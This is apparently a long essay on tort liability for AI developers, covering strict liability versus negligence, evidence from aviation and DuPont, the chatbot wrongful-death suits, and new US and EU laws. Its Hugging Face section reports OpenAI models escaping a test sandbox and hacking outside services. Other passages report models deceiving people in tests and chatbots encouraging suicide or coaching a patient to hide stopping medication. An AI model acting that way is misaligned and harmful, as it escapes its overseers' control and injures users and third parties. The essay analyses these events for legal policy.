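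Ramakrishnan, one of the three, was less hopeful by 2026. He now thinks that no change to the liability rules, by courts or legislatures, can adequately solve this problem. He also calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. He already preferred regulation in 2024, and now does so more firmly. He calls for advance regulation in which the government or neutral experts would check that developers are investigating their risks properly.

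Strict liability removes part of the problem, because what a company knew matters less and finding a flaw early saves it money. But plaintiffs still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and internal test results could help them do so. The punitive damages Weil proposes would make those results even riskier for a developer to have, because a jury would naturally start from the developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk.

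In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil himself also accepts that liability does not solve public-good problems. A new safety technique is a public good because any number of developers can use it at once and its inventor can hardly keep it secret. Liability gives a developer a reason to invest in safety research that reduces the damages it might owe, but not in research that mostly helps its rivals, so Weil suggests prizes and subsidies. He concedes that liability works poorly when a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first, and that it has little influence on governments.

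Developers sometimes contribute to harm too indirectly for any court to hold them liable. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that hurts someone. Meta contributed to that harm but would not be liable for it. Weil therefore accepts that some direct regulation of openly published models may be necessary. This is a large concession, since competitive pressure is one of the main reasons to fear that developers will cut corners.

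### The dispute over state courts

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that it was too early to rely heavily on state tort law, because norms for AI are still forming and nobody fully understands the technology. He was nearly as skeptical of new state statutes. Legislators were then considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them at state level. Large laboratories can afford compliance teams for dozens of different laws, but small ones may not. There are too few qualified auditors, and companies may end up producing paperwork without becoming safer. He wanted Congress to prevent fifty separate regimes.

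Weil replied that disagreement about the risks is a reason to use liability. A legislature has to agree on how dangerous AI is before it can decide how strict a rule should be, whereas a court only has to deal with an injury that has happened. The more harm AI turns out to cause, the more developers pay. He added that users who are hurt can put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor, but bystanders can't, so they need the law more.

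He also helped to design a Rhode Island bill. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it is doing. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer neglected. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

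Weil has the stronger argument about disagreement, at least for harms that leave an identifiable victim. He is less convincing that strict liability entirely avoids a patchwork of state laws. It avoids fifty different compliance checklists, but states could still disagree about which harms it covers, what counts as proof of causation and how high damages can go. Frazier's worry about judges' expertise is also still partly valid, because a jury that no longer has to assess the developer's care must still decide what the model did and why. However, Frazier's case supports federal rules and does little to support state laws for large developers. Federal rules would not protect people injured before Congress writes them.

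### Evidence from small aircraft

All of these arguments assume that liability changes what people do. Light aircraft provide some of the clearest evidence that it can. In 1994, Congress exempted the manufacturers of small planes from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cutoff to measure how liability affected accidents and the behavior of owners and pilots. According to Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent, the opposite of what supporters of liability would hope for.

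The likely explanation is that owners and pilots became more careful when they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. Manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the change in the law could not have altered the planes' design. The study therefore isolates the effect on the product's users, and cannot show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes.

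*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability can reduce safety by raising prices. Plane makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews calculate that this reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old planes, and the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession, so liability may not account for the whole fall in sales.

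In AI, both findings apply mainly to developers' customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its bank accounts can do a lot to prevent an accident, and it may take less care if the developer has to pay for every loss. If liability makes the newest models expensive, some customers may keep using older models or switch to free ones that nobody maintains, much as pilots turned to old and homebuilt planes. The findings apply much less to bystanders. A hospital hit by a worm that someone else's model wrote had no control over that model, so denying the hospital compensation would do little to make the model safer.

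### Why DuPont kept polluting

Liability is supposed to work well against large companies, because they have the money to pay damages. DuPont was one of the most respected companies in America, and for decades it used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents that emerged through litigation.

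In 1984, DuPont learned that the chemical PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. Its executives could have stopped using it or incinerated the waste, but they did neither and more than doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value that at $18.8 million as of 1984. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people who lived near the plant. The incinerator would have been worth building even if it had prevented only a tenth of that harm, and DuPont was plainly negligent under Hand's formula.

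But the calculation looked different for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually paid around $1.1 billion, most of it in a settlement of 3,500 lawsuits in 2017 and an earlier class action over drinking water. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, a dollar due in 33 years was worth less than five cents, and the whole bill came to only about $100 million in 1984 terms. If damage to the company's reputation is left aside, the incinerator would have saved DuPont money only if

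probability of being caught × $100 million > $18.8 million

which means a probability above about 19 percent.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives probably saw the risk as lower than that, because it took a run of unlikely events to hold DuPont to account. A farming family whose cattle had died happened to have a connection to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. In the early days of email, DuPont's lawyers wrote unguarded messages that the plaintiffs later obtained. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to offer residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and the resulting study of 65,000 people linked PFOA to the six diseases. If each of these events had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about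 6 percent.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. There may have been other ways for the truth to come out besides the improbable one that occurred, so the chance that at least one would work could have been well above 6 percent. Interest rates were also unusually high in 1984. At 4 percent, a dollar due in 33 years is worth 27 cents today, so a long delay weakens deterrence much less when rates are low.

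A single case can't show how often companies make such calculations, and Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender. They also cite a wider review of the evidence, published by Don Dewees and Michael Trebilcock in 1992, which found that tort law did particularly little to deter companies from causing environmental harm. That fits Shavell's analysis, since pollution is often hard to trace and slow to make people ill.

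For AI, then, the type of harm matters more than the size of the company. A worm that shuts down hospitals causes an immediate and obvious loss, so a solvent developer has good reason to fear a lawsuit if investigators can trace the worm to its model. Gradual harm, such as the effect of years of chatbot use on teenagers' mental health, is much more like the PFOA case. The developer would hold most of the evidence, and by the time anyone proved the connection, the executives responsible might have left. Shapira and Zingales found that the DuPont decision-makers of the 1980s had retired, died or otherwise escaped mention in the press by the time the story broke.

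DuPont also did what Ramakrishnan fears AI developers will do. In 1991, its scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, but executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Regulation also failed. The federal Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require tests of those chemicals only if it already had evidence of a substantial risk, and it relied on companies to report that evidence. When DuPont found PFOA near its plant at levels above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. In 1991, the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. A private lawsuit, rather than the EPA, finally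 uncovered DuPont's documents.

An AI law would repeat the mistake if it let developers decide which risks were serious enough to investigate and report. It would work better if it required specific tests regardless of what the developer expected to find, and gave someone outside the company access to the results.

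## What tort law demands of a frontier developer

DuPont's neighbors had a familiar kind of claim, because people have long sued over poisoned water. Someone hurt by an AI model has to rely on doctrines that courts developed for car crashes, faulty goods, explosives and careless employees. The four main ones in American law are negligence, products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and vicarious liability. According to Ramakrishnan, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today.

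### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the developer was careless in training, testing, securing, releasing or monitoring the model. Causation can be harder to prove. If more testing would not have changed the developer's safeguards or its decision to release the model, skipping the tests did not cause the injury.

The great strength of negligence is that it covers a model whether a company uses it only internally, lends it to an outside tester or publishes it for anyone to download. It can even apply when someone steals the model. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps anthrax must take care to prevent someone from stealing it and killing people with it. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who guards a dangerous model badly is in much the same position.

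Courts are more cautious about holding a seller liable when a customer misuses an ordinary product. A car dealer, for example, need not check that a buyer has a driving licence. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the new skills to steal from someone's crypto wallet. He thinks almost no court would make the developer pay merely because its model made the theft possible. But he disagrees with some people in the industry who, he says, think developers should never be liable for misuse.

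The biggest gap is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who carelessly prepared an audit owed nothing to a lender who relied on it and lost money. Under the same rule, a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless the developer was. Courts also restrict claims for emotional harm, so a child severely distressed by a chatbot's sexualized messages may have no claim either.

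Ramakrishnan wants courts to close these gaps with a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release an AI agent whose acts would be crimes or intentional torts if a human committed them. He does not want a general duty to prevent emotional harm, because users could then sue when a company retires a model they have become attached to. He finds support for the new duty in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let the victim of a banker's fraud sue the bank for poor supervision even though the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. Developers have had a comparable warning, because models have deceived people in laboratory tests.

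He also argues that developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior and should not be able to deny responsibility for it now. AI executives signed another set of safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This argument is less convincing than the comparison with the bank, because a moral promise is a weak basis for a legal duty and, as Ramakrishnan concedes, victims could hardly show they had relied on earlier commitments.

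### The malfunction rule

A claimant normally needs evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would waive this requirement when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a teenager to kill himself, and let the jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone. Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when the accident is a kind that usually results from carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that runs a red light. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), she says a court could find fault without examining the car's data.

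Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort in a human, as behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety, or as behavior that the developer had tried to prevent. In the milder version of his rule, the jury may find for the claimant but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Neither version covers a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

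The rule is a proposal, and the argument for it weakens as the number of users grows. If a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and does something terrible in one of them, even a very careful developer might have missed the fault, so the incident is weak evidence of how well the company tested its model. The same failure in one conversation out of a thousand would be strong evidence of poor testing. Courts that adopt the rule should therefore let developers show how rare the failure was and what they did to look for it.

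### Products liability

Products liability focuses on what the company sold. The claimant has to show that the model is a product, that the defendant distributed it commercially, and that a defect in it caused the injury. A flaw in a model usually exists in every copy, so the claim will normally concern the model's design or warnings rather than a manufacturing error.

Courts use two main tests for defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than its users would expect. The other compares the risks of the design with its benefits, taking into account any safer alternative. In California, a claimant using the second test only has to prove that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

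Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a California trial court decided that social media platforms are not, although it let negligence claims against them continue. The California decision could matter a great deal because many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in that state's courts.

Ramakrishnan shows that products liability has large gaps even if models are products. A model that a company uses only internally, or that a thief steals from its servers, has not been on sale. A developer that publishes a model for free is probably covered only if it had a commercial reason. The doctrine is also a poor fit for mistakes unrelated to design. For example, if a developer's human reviewers ignore signs that a customer is planning a cyberattack, the model itself may not be defective.

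Product liability law can also protect bystanders poorly, because it developed around consumers. In 1998, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer maker whose product had been used in a bomb, reasoning that the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer could make the same argument about a model that works well for its customers but helps one of them attack strangers.

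### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. To hold a developer strictly liable, a claimant would have to prove that the activity is uncommon, that it creates large risks even when people are careful, and that one of those risks led to the injury.

Judges would have to stretch strict liability to apply it to AI. They generally impose it on people who use dangerous things, not those who supply them, so a gun maker is not automatically liable for a shooting. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous models may soon be common. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability but acknowledges that it has traditionally covered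 physical harm, not stolen data or lost money.

A legislature could remove all these obstacles by statute, but it would still have to say which models or capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could draw a clear line. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software can help both a criminal trying to break in and an owner trying to fix the flaws first.

### Vicarious liability

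An employer is generally liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. Some scholars would treat an AI model like an employee of its developer. The claimant would then have to show that the model was acting for the developer, that its conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that the conduct was part of its assigned work.

This approach would solve the problem of the fraudulent sales agent, because fraud is a tort even when the victim loses only money. It works less well for an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, because the fraud has little to do with its job. A model that someone has downloaded to their own computer no longer acts for its developer either.

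It is also hard to define carelessness for a model. A court could compare its error rate with that of human doctors, but the comparison becomes circular if nearly all doctors use the same model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a chatbot says that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it a bad database. The chatbot's reliance on the database may have been reasonable, but the developer was careless in supplying it, and a court can find the developer negligent under ordinary negligence law.

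| Doctrine | Internal use | Free downloads | Misuse by others | Pure economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Covered | Covered | Sometimes covered, mainly if severe and foreseeable | Rarely covered |
| Products liability | Not covered | Probably only if the developer had a commercial reason | Only if the lack of safeguards is a defect | Generally not covered |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Possibly covered | Doubtful | Usually not covered | Traditionally not covered |
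| Vicarious liability (if courts extend it to AI) | Covered if part of the model's task | Not covered | Only if the model's own conduct was wrongful | Covered for fraud and similar wrongs |

### Can it be negligent to release a model at all?

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about harm that occurs even when a developer has taken every known precaution. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behavior that nobody can yet predict or prevent. A negligence claim over such a failure would fail because the claimant could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. On his view, only strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm.

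Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a British case from 1951, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

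Courts decline to question some risky choices, such as a truck driver's decision to take a longer, prettier route. Ramakrishnan thinks this is because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, and he sees no such acceptance of AI models that behave dangerously. He also found no case in which a developer defended itself by saying that its model's behavior was impossible to predict. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.

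He is right about the law, but his reply works best for models that do more harm than good. Weil's criticism still holds when releasing a model is reasonable but the model harms people anyway. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits a year and causes $1 billion in harm despite every sensible precaution. Releasing it is reasonable, so the victims would get nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability they would get their $1 billion, and a developer that earned $3 billion from the model would still release it.

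Suppose the developer earns only $800 million, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Strict liability would make the model unprofitable, and society would lose $9 billion in net benefits. This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. Weil again proposes subsidizing the benefits.

Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not fix a developer's incentives about particular answers. If someone asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe, a developer that must pay whenever a user misuses the answer will want the chatbot to refuse, even if nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. A grant for building better models would not change that. This argument is strong for information but much weaker for AI agents that steal or hack, because society loses little when a model refuses to steal.

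For that kind of misconduct, the two scholars disagree less than they first appear to. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict liability for flagrant malfunctions. Under the stronger version of his malfunction rule, the developer would avoid liability only by proving it had been careful. The two still disagree sharply about misuse by customers and about disasters that could bankrupt a company, where Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would give developers less reason to take care.

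Weil does not rely on damages alone either. In a February 2026 talk, described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he called for insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. These would be a tiered duty that applies before any harm occurs.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. One was already on the market and the other was still under development, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026). On July 16, Hugging Face told US law enforcement that an attacker had used an AI agent against it, but there was no human attacker.

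OpenAI did not realize its own models were responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had broken into other public services. Porcaro, citing Reuters for much of this, counted at least four breaches by July 29. The data known to have been stolen by then was fairly harmless, consisting of answers to a test of hacking skills.

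Other developers soon reported similar incidents. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) said in early August that Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies and that a Meta model had breached another during testing. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach.

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have good evidence of carelessness. Porcaro says OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, and the company took days to notice what had happened. Under the malfunction rule, Hugging Face might not need that evidence, because a person who broke into the same systems would probably have committed a crime.

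The harder question is whether Hugging Face suffered a loss that tort law recognizes. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything and the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers no compensation for this, citing *Intel v. Hamidi*, a 2003 decision by California's Supreme Court. A former employee had sent unwanted emails through Intel's system, and the court held that this was not a trespass because the emails neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. Hugging Face would have a better claim if the models had corrupted its files or shut down its servers.

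The other doctrines don't help much. Products liability would probably not apply because OpenAI was running the models itself, even though one of them was also on sale. Strict liability looks more promising, since something dangerous escaped from the place where its owner kept it. UK Human Rights Blog compares the breach to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s about a burst reservoir, but adds that English courts now apply the case only to isolated escapes from land. In America, strict liability's traditional focus on physical harm would be an obstacle. Vicarious liability fits the facts best if the models broke in to complete a task that OpenAI had given them, but courts would have to accept that they can treat a model like an employee.

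So Hugging Face could have strong proof of fault and still recover little. A patient injured because a model shut down a hospital's computers would be in a much better position, since negligence law clearly protects people against physical injury.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Most prominent lawsuits over AI injuries concern chatbots. The gaps that would trouble Hugging Face matter less in these cases, because the companies released their chatbots to the public and many of the claims are about deaths.

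The first major case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, who had been using one, died by suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones, according to Ramakrishnan. No jury heard the evidence, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

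OpenAI is still fighting a similar case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release the model before a Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and alleged that Adam was already mentally ill. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company also blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes both carelessness and causation but does not claim that the model's behavior was unforeseeable.

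Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025, and others have followed. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that lawyers filed three in San Francisco in October 2026. One is over the death of a healthy 15-year-old, and the plaintiffs in the other two say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

California courts are handling many of the claims about ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in a coordinated proceeding. One of the newer cases concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents say ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models did not let users override the rule on copyright but gave less weight to the rule on medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces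 Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* calls this the novel part of the case. The difference supports a design claim because it suggests that a safer alternative was feasible. OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint in court, though it says Wan used a model it has since withdrawn.

Cases with a third-party victim may be harder to win. After a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. If that is true, the model clearly malfunctioned. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims instead that ChatGPT failed to detect the threat in what the accused gunman told it. That is closer to ordinary misuse, so the case may depend on how far a developer must go to stop its customers from committing crimes.

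As of early December 2026, no jury or appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot developer is liable for a user's death. Settlements and early rulings show that these claims can survive a motion to dismiss, but they do not yet show how juries would judge a developer's care.

### New rules for everyone

Lawmakers have started to change general liability law without adding size thresholds. California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate the same year, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on products liability. Claimants would not have to argue that software is a product, but a product-based law may do little for victims of a model that was never on sale.

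Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded more directly to the summer's break-ins. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to AI agents. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking would be liable too. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop violations.

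This would address the weakest part of Hugging Face's claim, because the existing hacking law counts the cost of investigating and repairing a breach as a loss. It could also apply to OpenAI both as the developer and as the company running the agents. But the bill would not create strict liability, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for AI developers to senators at a hearing on September 30, Roll Call reported. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. The president, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, opposes the bill.

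The European Union has already revised its general liability law. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, a standard that protects bystanders better than one based on what consumers expect. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, and a company can be liable for defects it introduces in a later update.

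The directive is still narrower than Weil's strict liability. In most cases, a company can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI developer might use this defense for the unpredictable behavior that worries Weil, though it would be hard to maintain if the developer's own tests had revealed similar behavior. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It compensates only individuals, so a patient hurt in a cyberattack on a hospital could claim but the hospital could not.

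In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that depend on fault. It would have given claimants easier access to evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on the ordinary fault rules of whichever EU country's law applied.

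## Whether injured people can bring and prove their claims

General liability law gives a grieving family and a trillion-dollar developer the same rules, courts and right to appeal, but a right to sue is little use to someone who can't pay for the lawsuit or get the evidence. Legal scholars had been arguing about this problem for half a century before the first chatbot lawsuits.

### One-time litigants and repeat players

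Much of that argument starts from Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which sorts litigants by how often they go to court. A "one-shotter", such as someone hurt in a car accident, has a single case with a lot at stake. A "repeat player", such as an insurance company, has many similar cases, little at stake in each, and enough money to plan for the long run.

The repeat player gains advantages before any dispute by writing the standard contract and keeping its records with future lawsuits in mind. It already has specialist lawyers when a claim arrives, and it spreads the cost of their expertise over all its cases. It can also risk a heavy loss in one case if the strategy leaves it better off over a hundred. The accident victim has only one case, so they are more likely to take a safe settlement.

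Repeat players also have more reason to care about precedent. An accident victim wants compensation and has little interest in the rule a court announces. An insurer will face that rule in later cases, so it settles cases likely to produce a bad rule for it and fights cases likely to produce a good one. Over time, the decided cases come to favor the insurer even if every judge is impartial. Galanter cites research on disputes between car makers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000.

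The sums could be much larger in AI. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 similar claims of $1 million each, and an unfavorable appeals ruling would raise its chance of losing each one by ten percentage points. That ruling would add $100 million to its expected losses. If one family's appeal has a 20 percent chance of producing the ruling, the developer could offer the family almost $20 million more than the claim is worth and still expect to save money, and few families would refuse such an offer. The Garcia settlement fits this pattern, since it ended the dispute before any appeals court could rule on whether a chatbot is a product. But companies also settle for other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity.

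Galanter thought one-shotters could sometimes beat repeat players. A one-shotter can fight as hard as it likes without worrying about the next case, and lawyers who represent many accident victims can share information about settlements. Something similar is happening in the suits against OpenAI, where families who are new to the courts may have experienced lawyers. According to Ramakrishnan, many of the complaints over suicides and killings contain much the same allegations about rushed safety testing.

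### What the court records show

*Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) tested the theory on 5,904 decisions by sixteen state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties did better, but only by about five percentage points on average.

Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, studied published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1925 to 1988. These courts upheld 72 percent of the rulings they reviewed, so whoever won in the lower court usually won again. To allow for this, they measured each group's "net advantage", the share of its own appeals it won minus the share its opponents won when they appealed against it.

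| Type of party | Won, all cases | Won when it appealed | Opponents won when they appealed | Net advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 35.1% | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 48.2% | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 64.5% | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| Federal government | 70.0% | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

In cases between businesses and individuals, about half of which were torts, businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points. The gap went from 33.6 points in favor of businesses in 1937–1945 to 6.4 points in favor of individuals in 1961–1969, when the courts were liberal. Across all types of party, the stronger side's advantage remained after Songer and colleagues controlled for the judges' politics and the many weak criminal appeals. But in the US Supreme Court, success depended more on the justices' ideology than on the parties' resources, and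 in the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals did better than businesses.

There is good evidence that stronger parties win more often, but weaker evidence for Galanter's explanation that repeat playing gives them an advantage. Most studies use the type of party as a rough stand-in for experience. Songer and colleagues checked 50 business cases from 1988 and found that only 24 of the businesses had appeared in the federal appeals courts in the previous five years. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's article, argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* finds the relative success of repeat players well supported, but acknowledges that much of the research simply compares individuals with organizations.

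Win rates also leave out people who never got a decision, including those who couldn't find a lawyer and those who settled. A gap of six points suggests that an individual who reaches an appeals court has a reasonable chance against a company, but it doesn't show how many injured people get that far. The general climate in the courts may matter more than who the parties are. According to FindLaw, a study by the law professors Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman found that plaintiffs' win rate fell from 70 percent in 1985 to 30 percent in 1995, for reasons they could not explain, and then leveled off at about 35 percent.

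### Tracing harm to one model

A victim of a cyberattack may know that the attacker used AI but not whose AI it was. The developer may have a log of what happened if the attacker used the model through the developer's own servers, but there may be no record if the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for the riskier choice of publishing a model for anyone to download, because they are then harder to connect to the damage. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a jury may find the decision to publish careless. Strict liability lacks this offset because it doesn't depend on carelessness, and the victim still has the same difficulty proving the connection.

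Even if the victim identifies the model, the developer can argue that it made no difference. For example, a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it, or a user might already have been seriously ill.

Courts have relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would have defeated a whole class of good claims. In a 1998 case, a woman had died after a hospital's error led her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Her family could not show that the overdose had killed her, rather than the drug at a normal dose. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning could help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself, if the developer had skipped its tests for such behavior, but it would not help a hospital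 find out whose model wrote a computer worm.

Courts have sometimes divided damages among manufacturers when victims couldn't prove whose product had harmed them. Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters, and decades later few victims could say which company had made the pills their mothers took. California's Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. This approach would work much less well for AI because models differ greatly in their safeguards, whereas the pills were chemically identical. A careful developer with many customers would pay more than a careless one with few.

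A better precedent may be another California case, in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw how it happened. The state's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that runs a dangerous model on its own servers and carelessly keeps no logs.

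### Claims that cost more than they are worth

A faulty shopping agent that overcharges 50 million people by $20 each does $1 billion of damage, yet none of them has a reason to hire a lawyer. Galanter noticed the same problem with shoppers who are sold less than the weight they paid for.

The usual American solution is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, so that one law firm can afford to take on the company. But to award damages to a class, a court generally has to find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. The overcharged shoppers would probably meet that test, but families whose relatives died after using a chatbot probably would not, because each conversation and medical history is different. A developer's terms of service may also rule out class actions by requiring private arbitration.

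The contingency fee is the main way to fund large individual claims. The lawyer takes a share of the winnings, often a third, and earns nothing if the client loses. This lets people with no savings sue a rich company, but only if the lawyer expects the fee to justify the work. Suppose a family has a 40 percent chance of winning $3 million, so a one-third fee is worth $400,000 on average. If it takes $1.5 million of lawyers' time to learn how the developer trained and tested its model, no sensible firm will accept the case.

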